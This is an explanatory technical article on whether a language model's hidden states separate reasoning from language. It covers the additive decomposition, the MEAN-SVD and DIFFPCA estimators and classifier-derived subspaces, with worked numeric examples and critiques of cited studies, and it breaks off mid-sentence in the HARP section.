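# Does a language model's residual stream separate reasoning from surface language? How to estimate the two parts and test the claim

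## Hidden states, subspaces and what the separation claim says

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most such models work in many languages, but not equally well. *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-2.5-Instruct-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model solved 92.4% of the problems in English and 16.8% of the same problems in Swahili. The paper suggests that the model's internal state holds reasoning and language as separable components, and that the language component interferes with the reasoning. If so, removing the language component would improve the model's reasoning in every language.

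Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "separable" means. It can refer to where vectors lie (the geometric sense) or to what the model does with them (the functional sense).

### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the step at layer j as

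h(j) = h(j−1) + f(j)

where f(j) is a vector that the layer computes from the states of this token and all earlier ones. The layer adds to the old vector and does not replace it. Each layer in fact makes two additions: an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at its own position. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position a hidden state, h. In the smallest version of Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, d is 4,096 and there are 32 layers. After the last layer the model multiplies h by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and the resulting scores (logits) determine the probabilities of the next token.

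Any one of those 4,096 numbers may not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector u of length 1. The dot product u·h measures how far h extends along u, and is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If u·h is high whenever the text is French and low whenever it is English, u is a candidate language direction.

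Several directions together span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding them. The smallest number of directions that suffices is the subspace's rank, r. It is convenient to choose them at right angles to one another and to write them as the columns of a matrix U with d rows and r columns, called an orthonormal basis. The part of h that lies in the subspace is then UUᵀh: the product Uᵀh measures h along each of the r directions, and multiplying by U rebuilds a vector from those measurements. This is the orthogonal projection of h onto the subspace. Subtracting it gives

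h′ = h − UUᵀh

which lies in the orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors at right angles to the subspace. If d is 4,096 and r is 10, the complement still has 4,086 dimensions. That makes the removal of a language subspace look like a minor edit, but the count of dimensions is a poor guide here, since a large share of h may lie in those ten.

### The additive model and its interaction term

Suppose a researcher has the same mathematics problems in several languages and records the hidden state at the last token of each. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a model in which the state for problem i in language ℓ is a sum of five terms:

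h = μ + c(i) + g(ℓ) + q(i, ℓ) + ε

Here μ is the mean over all problems and languages. The problem effect c(i) is what problem i adds in every language, and the language effect g(ℓ) is what language ℓ adds to every problem. The interaction q(i, ℓ) is what the combination of problem i and language ℓ adds beyond those two effects, and ε is noise, for example from the translator's choice of words. This is a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) with vectors in place of single numbers. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) applies the same decomposition to two other factors, a token's position and the text it belongs to.

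The effects can be estimated with simple averages. For instance, *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) averages hidden states over all texts in one language and subtracts the content average shared by the parallel texts, which leaves an estimate of g(ℓ). The interaction q is harder to isolate because, with only one translation per language, it is combined with ε in a single remainder. Separating the two would require several paraphrases of each problem in each language.

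Why the interaction matters becomes visible when one subtracts the state for a problem in language s from the state for the same problem in language t:

h(i, t) − h(i, s) = [g(t) − g(s)] + [q(i, t) − q(i, s)] + noise

The first bracket is the same for every problem. If the second is close to zero, translation shifts every hidden state by nearly the same vector, and projecting out that vector's direction makes the two versions nearly coincide. Otherwise, the shift varies between problems and no single direction accounts for it.

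This example uses the question "What is ninety-two minus seven?" in English and French. The French for ninety-two is *quatre-vingt-douze*, literally "four-twenty-twelve", so it contains a small calculation that the English word lacks. A model might therefore represent the French ninety-two a little differently. The example also includes a second question, "twelve minus seven", because one question isn't enough to detect an interaction. The French word for twelve, *douze*, contains no calculation. The vectors below are invented, with d = 3.

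| Question | English | French | French minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 7 | (2, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | (−2, 0, 0) |
| 92 − 7, no interaction | (2, 3, 2) | (0, 3, 2) | (−2, 0, 0) |
| 92 − 7, with interaction | (2, 3, 2) | (0, 3, 4) | (−2, 0, 2) |

Without interaction, the language direction is u = (1, 0, 0). Projecting it out sets the first number to zero and leaves the other two unchanged, so "ninety-two minus seven" becomes (0, 3, 2) in both languages.

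With interaction, the average difference over the two questions is (−2, 0, 1), so a researcher who estimates one language direction from the averages gets (−2, 0, 1) divided by its length, √5. Projecting this direction out turns the English "ninety-two minus seven" into (1.2, 3, 2.4) and the French into (1.6, 3, 3.2), which still differ by (0.4, 0, 0.8). For "twelve minus seven", the remaining difference is the opposite, (−0.4, 0, −0.8). The direction captures 90% of the squared length of the French–English difference for the first question and 80% for the second, so projecting out a direction that captures most of the difference can still leave the two languages distinguishable. The projection also changes the third number, which held information about the French ninety-two.

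An interaction can also spread over far more dimensions than a language effect. Eleven languages have eleven means, and the differences among eleven points span at most ten dimensions. The interaction can span up to (problems − 1) × (languages − 1) dimensions, which is 249 × 10 = 2,490 for 250 problems in eleven languages. A ten-dimensional subspace can therefore contain the whole language effect and still miss nearly all of the interaction. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses the same bound for an artificial language with 60 word forms and four word classes, where it is 59 × 3 = 177. The interaction there is what is specific to "walk" as a verb, beyond what belongs to "walk" and to verbs in general.

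There is no agreed threshold for what counts as small, but the quantity can be measured. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) does this for two other factors, the task and the current token. It first computes the fraction of the hidden states' variance that the two factors together leave unexplained, then runs a separate analysis of variance to see whether their effects add. Both steps are necessary because two factors can jointly explain almost all the variance without any additive structure, if each combination of them has its own unpredictable vector.

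Under the additive model, clustering by language is compatible with separation. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) took 400,000 sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and measured how far their vectors lay from each language's average vector. The sentences formed three clear clusters by language. This is evidence against the idea that some layers are neutral between languages, but not against additivity, because a large g(ℓ) with no interaction would produce the same clusters.

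### Where the idea came from

Zhao and colleagues took the additive assumption from earlier work. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) studied an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors but does not generate text. Google had trained it on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They reasoned that if its vector space is multilingual, the shift between a sentence and its translation should depend only on the pair of languages and not on the sentence, which means the interaction should be zero. To test this, they computed the average English-to-German shift over 5,000 sentence pairs, added it to each English sentence vector and looked up the nearest German one. It was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers. That is far above chance, but the test is lenient because the interaction only has to be smaller than the distance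 between the vectors of different sentences.

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, explicitly hypothesized that these representations consist of a language-specific component plus a language-neutral one that carries the meaning. They estimated the language-specific component as each language's mean vector and subtracted it. For one encoder, this raised the share of sentences whose nearest vector in another language was the correct translation from 77.6% to 83.8%. Fitting a linear map from each language into English on a small set of translations instead raised it to 98.3%. A linear map, unlike a fixed offset, can shift different sentences by different amounts, so the larger gain suggests that the difference between languages was not one constant vector. After the subtraction, a classifier could still identify the language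 among 73 with 85.3% accuracy, down from 96.0%.

In *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used one shared subspace instead of a separate mean for each language. They stacked the mean vectors of all languages, found the few directions along which the means differ, and projected those directions out. Zhao and colleagues later applied this method to models that generate text.

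In early 2024, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 prompts with a single correct next word, such as a request to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese. They used a technique known as the logit lens, which applies the final output matrix at intermediate layers to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the largest Llama-2, with 80 layers, no sensible word appeared in the first 40. From about layer 41 to 70, the English "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word, which became more probable only in the last ten layers. English made up 89.7% of the training data, and Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers hold concepts that merely lie closer to English words than to others. This was more cautious than earlier press reports, which claimed that such models think in English and translate at the end. They also pointed out that the logit lens cannot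 detect any part of h at right angles to the word vectors, and that part makes up most of h in the middle layers. The experiment used one-word answers, so it provides little evidence about how a model solves a problem of several steps.

The other source of the idea is neuroscience. Zhao and colleagues cite brain-imaging work by Martin Monti, Evelina Fedorenko, Marie Amalric, Stanislas Dehaene and others, who reported that the brain regions used to understand and produce language stay largely inactive while people reason. Zhao and colleagues therefore expected a similar division in language models. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, by Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, including Fedorenko (2025), offers some indirect support. They found that language models predicted brain activity better in areas that respond consistently to a concept, whether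 it is presented as a sentence, a word cloud or a picture, even where those areas are not strongly sensitive to language. They conclude only that the models "might" represent meaning that is shared across these formats.

The brain analogy is a weak argument for separation in the residual stream. Brain regions are separate pieces of tissue, and a scanner can show that one is active while another is quiet. A hidden state is a single vector that every block adds to and every later block uses as input. The architecture doesn't reserve any part of that vector for language, so any division would have to come from training.

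### Five claims in one phrase

"Reasoning and language are separate" can mean at least five things:

1. **Capture.** A subspace holds the differences between hidden states of the same problem in different languages.
2. **Containment.** That subspace holds all the information about language, so that nothing outside it reveals which language the text is in.
3. **Non-overlap.** The subspace does not overlap the part of the state that carries the reasoning.
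4. **Separate use.** The model uses the language part to choose its words and the reasoning part to solve the problem.
5. **Benefit.** Removing the language part improves the reasoning.

It is tempting to read the list as a ladder, but no claim on it implies the next.

Capture does not guarantee containment, because capture measures squared length, and even a very small difference can identify the language. Suppose French and English states differ by (10, 0.1). The first direction captures 99.99% of the squared length. But if the second number is always 0 in English and 0.1 in French, a classifier can use it alone to identify the language every time. Language information can also remain outside the subspaces estimated in real models. On the grade-school problems, Punglia and colleagues estimated ten-dimensional language subspaces that captured between 24% and 46% of the squared length of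 translation differences at the middle layers where capture was lowest. After they projected the subspaces out, freshly trained classifiers still identified the language correctly more than 99.7% of the time.

Containment is easy to achieve if overlap is allowed. The entire d-dimensional space contains all the language information, but removing it removes everything else too. Overlap also occurs in smaller subspaces. Xie and colleagues found that theirs carried a great deal of information about syntax, which may count as surface language, but a model has to parse "five fewer than twice as many" before it can set up the equation. It is also unclear what counts as the reasoning part. The obvious candidate in the additive model is the problem effect c(i), but this includes everything that survives translation, such as the topic, the names of the people in the story and the length of the question.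 Zhao and colleagues make their language subspace orthogonal to a single vector that the languages share, but they impose this orthogonality when fitting the subspace, and the shared vector is not a measurement of reasoning.

Two parts of the hidden state can be at right angles and still not have separate uses. Each block computes from the whole vector, and its weights can combine any direction with any other. Llama-2 and similar models also rescale the vector to a fixed length before a block processes it, so changing one part can change the size of the other. For example, suppose a state is (3, 4), with language in the first number and reasoning in the second. Rescaled to length 1, it is (0.6, 0.8). If the language number is set to zero first, the state becomes (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1), and the reasoning number is a quarter larger than before. Evidence for separate use therefore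 has to come from changing the state and observing the output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which hidden states copied from one run of a model into another switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16. It made no measurable difference whether the copied state came from the matching passage or a random one, and the content of the passage began to carry over only at layer 17. This is fairly good evidence that a signal for the output language can act without content, but it does not show that the model ignores the signal when it works out an answer. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which describes languages as "largely separable but not independent", finds that adding language directions shifts the logits systematically but gives only limited control over the generated text.

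The step from separate use to benefit is the least secure, because a gain in accuracy is arguably evidence against separate use. If the model solved problems with the reasoning part alone, deleting the language part would not change its accuracy. A gain suggests that the language part had been interfering, and therefore that the two were not separate in the unedited model. Zhao and colleagues explain their results in terms of "entanglement", so their hypothesis is better read as the claim that an intervention can separate reasoning from language, not that the model already keeps them apart. Accuracy could also rise without any interference, because a model that has lost track of the requested language may answer in English, where it was already stronger.

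## Choosing the data and estimating the language subspace

Testing any of these claims starts with estimating the language subspace. Two studies of the same model can get different results because they use different texts, record h at different tokens, or compute the basis U from those recordings differently.

### The same problems in eleven languages

Translations hold the content fixed while the language changes. Zhao and colleagues started with MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in English. They used Google Translate to translate its 7,500 training problems into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, which gives 82,500 texts in eleven languages. They tested on MGSM, the grade-school problems on which Qwen-2.5-7B did much worse in Swahili than in English. MGSM has only 250 problems, but professional translators produced the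 versions in the other ten languages. Punglia and colleagues also use MATH to find directions, because it is large enough, and MGSM to test those directions on another corpus.

If the English version of a problem is in the fitting set and the French version is in the test set, the test content isn't new. Punglia and colleagues therefore keep all eleven language versions of each problem together when they split MATH into 3,750 problems for fitting and 3,750 for evaluation. For tests on MGSM, they fit on all 7,500 MATH problems. They point out that a difference between the two results can't be attributed to the corpus alone, because the size of the fitting sample also changes.

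Xie and colleagues did without translations, collecting 10,000 unmatched sentences per language from web pages. This makes many more languages available, but it mixes differences in language with differences in subject matter. If the Japanese pages contain more product listings than the German ones, the difference between the two averages partly reflects that content.

The corpus used to estimate the language subspace can have a large effect on results. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier to label English product reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on reviews in other languages. With vectors from XLM, a multilingual encoder, accuracy on Japanese reviews was 65.2% before any removal, 65.4% after they removed a subspace fitted on Wikipedia, and 58.2% after they removed one fitted on web pages. Accuracy on German reviews rose from 69.1% to 73.8% with Wikipedia and 77.2% with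 web pages. On a test of answer retrieval with another encoder, the two corpora gave almost the same results.

### What translation changes besides the language

Parallel text removes differences in subject matter, but other differences remain, so Punglia and colleagues call what they measure "language-associated variation" rather than pure language.

One such difference is tokenization. Tokenizers usually cut text in less common languages into more pieces, so the last token of a Telugu question comes later than the last token of its English original. Any part of h that depends on position would then end up in the Telugu average. Punglia and colleagues report that 78.8% of the Telugu answers from unedited Qwen2.5-7B reached the 512-token limit. This is consistent with a tokenizer that splits Telugu finely, although a model that repeats itself would also reach the limit.

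Script is another confound. English, French, German, Spanish and Swahili use the Latin alphabet, and the other six languages do not. A direction that separates Russian from German might represent the Russian language or only the Cyrillic alphabet. Russian problems written in Latin letters would help distinguish the two.

Differences in wording and translation errors matter mainly when they are systematic. Averaging over 7,500 problems shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 87, the square root of 7,500, so occasional errors nearly disappear. But an error that Google Translate makes every time, such as a wrong Swahili word for "remainder", stays in the Swahili average at full size. Zhao and colleagues warn that machine translation may introduce inaccuracies and that mathematics is particularly hard to translate. They give this as one of two reasons why fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model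 on translated MATH problems and solutions lowered its average MGSM accuracy from 55.8% to 49.1%. Their language subspace comes from the same translated problems, so the warning applies to it as well. Comparing machine and human translations of the same problems would show how much the errors matter, but MATH and MGSM can't be used for this because they contain different problems.

The most serious confound is probably that the model solves more problems in some languages than in others. Qwen-2.5-7B fails on most Swahili problems, so the average Swahili state comes mostly from questions that the model cannot answer. Any difference between these states and states in which the model has set up the right equation will look like a difference between Swahili and English. An estimator that compares languages will assign that difference to the language subspace, even though it concerns the reasoning.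 Restricting the fit to problems that the model solves in every language would reduce this confound, but it would leave few Swahili problems, most of them easy.

### Token position, prompt template and layer

The model produces one hidden state per prompt token at each layer. Both Zhao and colleagues and Punglia and colleagues record only the state at the last token. The model computes each state from the current and earlier tokens, so only the last one can draw on the whole question. The model also predicts the first token of its answer at that position. Xie and colleagues mostly average the states over all the tokens of a sentence, which makes sense for encoders because each token's state can draw on every other token.

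The last token depends on the prompt template, the fixed text that a chat model expects around the user's message. Without a template, an English question and its Japanese translation may end in different punctuation marks, which would account for part of the difference between their last-token states. If a template ends every prompt with the same marker, the last tokens are identical, so any difference between their states must come from attention to earlier tokens.

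The exact token position can matter a lot, as it does in GLM-Z1-9B, an open reasoning model from Z.ai. Its template ends with an opening think prefix, after which the model writes out its reasoning. Punglia and colleagues took 64 MGSM problems in each language and compared the state at the token just before this prefix with the state at the final token after it. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Between these two states it averaged 0.645 over eleven languages and 40 layers, an angle of about 50 degrees. The vector from the first state to the second was, on average, 86.5% as long as the first state.

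The two positions may still give the same language subspace. The estimators below depend only on the differences between languages, which don't change if the prefix adds the same vector in every language. The average cosine for each language lies between 0.634 and 0.661, which is compatible with a common shift but doesn't establish one. Punglia and colleagues fitted their subspaces after the prefix and did not test whether their results also hold before it. A similar question arises for Qwen3, which can answer with or without a visible reasoning phase. Punglia and colleagues recorded its states with that phase turned off, while Zhao and colleagues evaluated it with the phase turned on.

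Researchers also tend to apply the subspace to prompts and token positions they did not fit it on. Punglia and colleagues record the states for the bare question, but when they edit the model, the prompt also contains eight worked examples, and they change the state at every token. This assumes that the language directions are the same at the end of a question and in the middle of a worked example.

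Both studies fit a separate basis at each layer, because the directions that distinguish languages may change from layer to layer. Zhao and colleagues plotted states of Qwen-2.5-7B before and after removal at layers 5, 14 and 27. At layer 5, the languages were not far apart even before removal. Removal brought them closest together at layer 14 and left them more distinct at layer 27. These plots show only two dimensions out of several thousand, so the languages could still differ in the others. Editing several consecutive layers also creates a mismatch. For example, the basis for layer 11 comes from unedited states, but the edit at layer 10 has already changed the state that reaches layer 11.

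The best layer can also depend on whether the language subspace has been removed. In the product-review test, Xie and colleagues found that vectors from layers 11 and 24 of XLM-R, a larger encoder, gave average accuracies of 80.3% and 79.8% before removal. After removal, layer 24 reached 88.5% and layer 11 only 81.3%, so choosing layer 11 in advance would have missed most of the gain.

### The difference between two means

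With two languages, s and t, the simplest estimator averages the states in each language and takes the direction from one average to the other:

u = (m(t) − m(s)) / ‖m(t) − m(s)‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. If both averages use the same problems, the problem effects c(i) cancel. The method assumes the interaction is small.

One way to use the means is to subtract each language's mean from every state in that language, as Libovický and colleagues did. This preserves the differences among, say, the English states. Another is projection, which sets the coordinate along u to zero in every state. If three English states have the values 1, 2 and 3 along u, subtracting their mean gives −1, 0 and 1, whereas projection gives 0 for all three. Projection can be applied without knowing which language a text is in, but it also removes anything else that varies along u.

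The additional deletion seems to have helped on one task. Xie and colleagues searched for the English translations of sentences in 36 languages. With the encoder that Pires and colleagues studied, the nearest vector was the correct translation for 37.5% of sentences originally, 39.6% after they subtracted the means, and 44.6% after they projected out a subspace fitted to the means of all languages. For XLM, subtraction lowered the figure from 28.1% to 27.1%, and projection raised it to 33.2%. This doesn't show that the deleted variation is irrelevant to reasoning, because finding the right sentence among at most 1,000 candidates requires less detail than solving a mathematics problem.

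### MEAN-SVD

Eleven languages have 55 pairwise differences, which would be inconvenient to handle one by one. Zhao and colleagues summarize them in a single basis, using a method that Punglia and colleagues call MEAN-SVD. The method is adapted from *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2020). Piratla and colleagues wanted a classifier that also works in domains absent from its training data, such as digits rotated to new angles. Their method changes only the network's last layer, where it learns one component common to all domains and others specific to each training domain. After training, it keeps only the common component. Xie and colleagues replaced domains with languages and classifier weights with mean sentence vectors, and Zhao and colleagues adopted their version.

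The method approximates the mean of each language ℓ as

m(ℓ) ≈ a + Uγ(ℓ)

where the anchor a is a vector shared by all languages, the r columns of U are the language directions, and γ(ℓ) holds the r coordinates of language ℓ along them. It requires a to be at right angles to U. Among all choices that satisfy this requirement, it looks for the one with the smallest total squared error. It does so in two stages.

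The first stage finds the directions:

1. Average the language means, which gives a first anchor a₀.
2. Subtract a₀ from each mean.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition (SVD) to the resulting vectors. This is a standard matrix operation that returns orthogonal directions, in order of how much of the total squared length each one accounts for. Keep the first r.
4. Rebuild an approximate mean for each language from a₀ and those r directions.

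Zhao and colleagues label the second stage "Force orthogonality":

5. Find the shortest vector w whose dot product with every approximate mean is 1, and divide it by its squared length. The result is the refined anchor a.
6. Subtract a from each approximate mean, apply the SVD again and return the first r directions as U.

Suppose there are three languages, with d = 3 and r = 1. The language means are (3, 2, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0). Their average, the first anchor, is (3, 1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which all lie along the second axis, so the language direction is (0, 1, 0). The anchor and this one direction are enough to rebuild all three means exactly.

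The first anchor, (3, 1, 0), is not perpendicular to the language direction, (0, 1, 0), because their dot product is 1. The second stage finds the shortest vector whose dot product with each of the three means is 1, which is w = (1/3, 0, 0). Dividing w by its squared length, 1/9, gives the refined anchor (3, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to the language direction. Subtracting this anchor from the means leaves (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These all lie along the second axis, so the language direction is still (0, 1, 0) and the second stage has changed only the anchor.

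The same happens with nearly any set of means. Since w has the same dot product with every approximate mean, it is at right angles to all the differences between them, and therefore to U. It follows that

a = a₀ − UUᵀa₀

so the refined anchor is the first anchor minus its component inside the language subspace. Moving the anchor in this way adds the same vector, UUᵀa₀, to every deviation from it. That vector lies in the subspace already, so no deviation can leave the subspace. The differences between the deviations do not change either, so together they still span all of it.

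There are two degenerate exceptions. If the means vary along fewer than r directions, the remaining columns of U are arbitrary, and the two SVD runs may fill them differently. If the line or plane through the means passes through the origin, no vector w has the required dot products. Neither case is likely with eleven means in several thousand dimensions.

The orthogonality step would therefore succeed on any data. Replacing the eleven languages with eleven random groups of English problems, or with eleven randomly generated vectors, would still produce an anchor at right angles to the subspace. The algorithm guarantees the right angle, so it is no evidence that a language model separates language from anything else. Piratla and colleagues go on to use the common component, so its exact position matters for their method. Zhao and colleagues edit hidden states with U alone, and would get the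 same edit at the same rank without the second stage.

The anchor helps to interpret a pattern in Zhao and colleagues' plots, where the other languages moved toward English and English hardly moved. When the subspace contains all the differences between the language means, removing it completely moves every mean to the refined anchor. In the example, all three means end up at (3, 0, 0). The second language's mean was already there, so it seems to stay in place while the others move toward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that English may serve as the dominant anchor because it dominates the training data. But the pattern requires only that the English mean has a small component inside the subspace, which could have other causes.

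However, the second stage can change the order of the directions. Suppose four languages have the means (3, 6, 0), (3, 4, 0), (3, 5, 2) and (3, 5, −2), and r = 2. The means differ most along the third axis, so the first SVD puts that axis first. The refined anchor is again (3, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves values of 6, 4, 5 and 5 along the second axis. The second SVD therefore puts the second axis first, even though the languages differ less along it. The plane is the same, but fitting at rank 2 and keeping only the first column gives a different direction from fitting at rank 1, so it is safer to repeat the fit for every rank.

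Xie and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both print the wrong formula for the first anchor. They divide the sum of the means by d, the number of dimensions. The proof in the appendix by Xie and colleagues requires the deviations from the anchor to sum to zero, which happens only when the sum of the means is divided by the number of languages. With eleven languages and d = 4,096, the printed formula would make the first anchor about 0.3% of its proper size. The SVD would then find mostly what the languages have in common, and the edit would remove it. Punglia and colleagues divide by the number of languages and report that their code matches the version that Zhao and colleagues released, so the error is probably only in print.

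The other misprint is in the projection. With strength λ, the correct formula is

h′ = h − λUUᵀh

Zhao and colleagues print the two matrices in the opposite order, as UᵀU in the notation used here. Since U is d × r, UᵀU is r × r and cannot multiply a vector of d numbers. Xie and colleagues use the correct order, UUᵀ.

### Rank and the choice of languages

MEAN-SVD on eleven languages can return at most ten meaningful directions, because the differences among eleven means span at most ten dimensions. This limit comes from reducing each language to one mean, not from how complicated languages are. With 37 languages, the method could return up to 36.

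Removing a higher-rank subspace is not always better. Xie and colleagues got their best sentence retrieval results at the highest rank they tried, but in the product-review test with XLM-R, removing two directions gave an average accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 81.3% for removing the full subspace. They suggest that classification is more sensitive than retrieval to a loss of meaning.

The directions also depend on which languages are in the sample. MEAN-SVD weights every language equally, so adding Italian and Portuguese would increase the weight of whatever distinguishes Romance languages from the rest. Xie and colleagues plotted 36 languages along the first two directions and found that they grouped by family, which suggests that the leading directions reflect more than accidents of the sample. They found no direction for any single grammatical property. A basis fitted on one set of languages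 may still miss what is specific to another, and leaving some languages out of the fit would test this.

### DIFFPCA

MEAN-SVD averages over problems before it looks for directions, so it cannot detect a change that translation makes in one direction for some problems and in the opposite direction for others. Punglia and colleagues propose an alternative, DIFFPCA, that makes the comparison within each problem:

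1. For each problem, average the states of its eleven versions.
2. Subtract this average from each version. Under the additive model, this removes μ and c(i) and leaves the language effect, the interaction and noise.
3. Divide each remainder by its length, so that a few very large states do not dominate the result.
4. Subtract the overall average of the remainders and find the r directions along which they vary most. This is a principal component analysis (PCA).

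The two methods can give completely different results. The next example, again with invented numbers, has the same language means as before, but they now come from two problems.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 0, −2) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Problem B | (4, 2, −2) | (4, 0, 2) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Language mean | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |

MEAN-SVD uses only the bottom row, so it returns the second axis. DIFFPCA subtracts (2, 1, 0) from the versions of problem A, which leaves (0, 1, 2), (0, −1, −2) and (0, 0, 0). For problem B it subtracts (4, 1, 0), which leaves (0, 1, −2), (0, −1, 2) and (0, 0, 0). The third axis accounts for 80% of the squared length of these remainders, so at rank one DIFFPCA returns the third axis, which is orthogonal to MEAN-SVD's. At rank two DIFFPCA returns both the second and third axes. Neither method returns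 the first axis, along which the problems differ but the languages do not.

The third axis in this example is a pure interaction, and it is debatable whether it belongs in a language subspace. It changes under translation, and an edit that leaves it in place leaves the languages different. But it might also represent something about the problem, like the small calculation inside the French word for ninety-two. DIFFPCA assumes that directions along which translation repeatedly moves the state are language directions, even if the movement depends on the problem. The resulting subspace can account for more of the difference between languages, but it is also more likely to include part of the reasoning.

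DIFFPCA is also not limited to ten directions, because the versions of each problem can differ along ten directions of their own. Punglia and colleagues try ranks of up to 100. However, DIFFPCA needs parallel text, while MEAN-SVD can work with unrelated texts in each language. DIFFPCA is also more sensitive to translation errors, because PCA works with squared deviations, which cannot cancel the way random errors do in a mean. A bad Swahili translation also affects the other ten languages, since it shifts the average that step 2 subtracts from them. Step 3 makes this worse by giving remainders that are mostly noise the same weight as the others.

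In the four models Punglia and colleagues studied, the two kinds of subspace capture similar shares of the differences between translations, and these shares rise and fall together from layer to layer. Punglia and colleagues note that this agreement does not mean the subspaces contain the same directions. To test whether either construction picks out anything specific to language, they also fit a PCA to the normalized states without subtracting problem averages or using language labels, and generate random subspaces of the same rank.

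### The weights of a language classifier

A researcher can also train a classifier to recognize the language and take the directions that it uses. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They translated part of CounterFact, a collection of factual statements with the answer left out, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". Their appendix describes recording the state at the last token of each prompt and training a logistic regression at every layer to predict the prompt's language. (The main text describes a classifier for the language of each individual token, which is a different task.)

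Such a classifier has a weight vector w(ℓ) and a constant b(ℓ) for each language, and it chooses the language with the highest score, w(ℓ)·h + b(ℓ). The weight vectors span the language subspace, because a change in h orthogonal to all of them leaves every score the same. With c languages, the subspace has at most c dimensions. Hong and colleagues obtain an orthonormal basis by applying an SVD to the transposed weight matrix. Their appendix keeps the left singular vectors, which have only c entries, but the basis requires the right singular vectors, which have d entries.

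This construction assumes that the languages differ only in what the classifier uses, and it can give a very different subspace from the one the means give. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that French and English states differ on average by (10, 0.1), and that within each language the first number varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference of means points almost exactly along the first axis. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, so its weights are proportional to 10/100 = 0.1 and 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000, and it relies almost entirely on the second axis. Removing that direction would make this classifier useless but leave more than 99.9% of the squared length of the average difference.

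With several thousand dimensions, many different sets of weights can identify the language perfectly, but training returns only one. Punglia and colleagues retrained probes after their projections and found that a new classifier could still identify the language from what remained. LEACE, a later method for removing a property from hidden states, deals with this problem by changing the projection.

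Hong and colleagues call the orthogonal complement of their language subspace the "semantic subspace", but the construction does not justify that name. The complement contains everything that this one classifier does not use, including position, syntax and any remaining information about the language.

Their experiment gives the name some support. They split the hidden states at layer 15 into the two components, followed each through the remaining layers, and applied the output matrix to each separately. The prompt, written in English, French or German, asked for the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes. The language component gave mostly function words and word fragments in the language of the prompt, such as "the" in English and "nicht" in German. The most probable token from the complement was the English word "Dutch" for all three prompts, which fits the finding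 by Wendler and colleagues that concepts in the middle layers lie closer to English words.

A second example, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, was less clear. When the model was asked in which city Charles Alfred Pillsbury died, the complement gave "Minneapolis" as the first token for French, German and Spanish. For English, its five most probable tokens were "order", "aug", "which" and two versions of "Charles". Hong and colleagues also plot the language components, which cluster by language, but this is unsurprising because they chose directions that separate the languages.

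Their method of tracing the components also limits the conclusion. It keeps the attention weights and the activations of the feed-forward blocks at the values the model computed from the complete state. It then divides each feed-forward neuron's output between the two components, giving more to the component that activates the neuron more strongly. Each component therefore receives a share of a computation that used both. If the language component were missing from layer 15 onward, the attention weights and activations would change, and the complement might no longer lead to "Dutch".

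## Estimating the reasoning part directly

The remainder after removing a language subspace, which Hong and colleagues called the "semantic subspace", contains more than reasoning. Besides the equation the model is setting up, it holds the topic of the story, the format of the prompt, the position of the token and a good deal of noise. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather to a problem changes much of this without changing the solution, while changing "seven" to "eight" changes little other than the solution.

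If reasoning is defined as what remains after subtracting language, the definition also depends on how the language subspace is estimated. The calculation in the French *quatre-vingt-douze* (92, or 4 × 20 + 12) may count as reasoning if MEAN-SVD estimates that subspace, and as language if DIFFPCA does.

To estimate the reasoning part directly, we have to specify what distinguishes it from everything else in a hidden state. The attempts so far differ almost completely on this. One defines reasoning as the part that least affects the model's next word, while another finds it along directions defined by their effect on words.

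### Directions that the output matrix nearly ignores

*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an analogy with people, who reason first and then put part of the result into words. In the last step before producing words, a language model multiplies its state by the output matrix, W. *HARP* calls the part of the state that W passes on "semantic" and the part that it filters out "reasoning".

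To find the two parts, they apply an SVD to W itself, so the subspaces don't depend on any choice of texts. The SVD gives d orthogonal directions v₁, …, v_d, each with a singular value σᵢ, the factor by which W stretches a vector along vᵢ. If a hidden state has the coordinate aᵢ along vᵢ, its scores are

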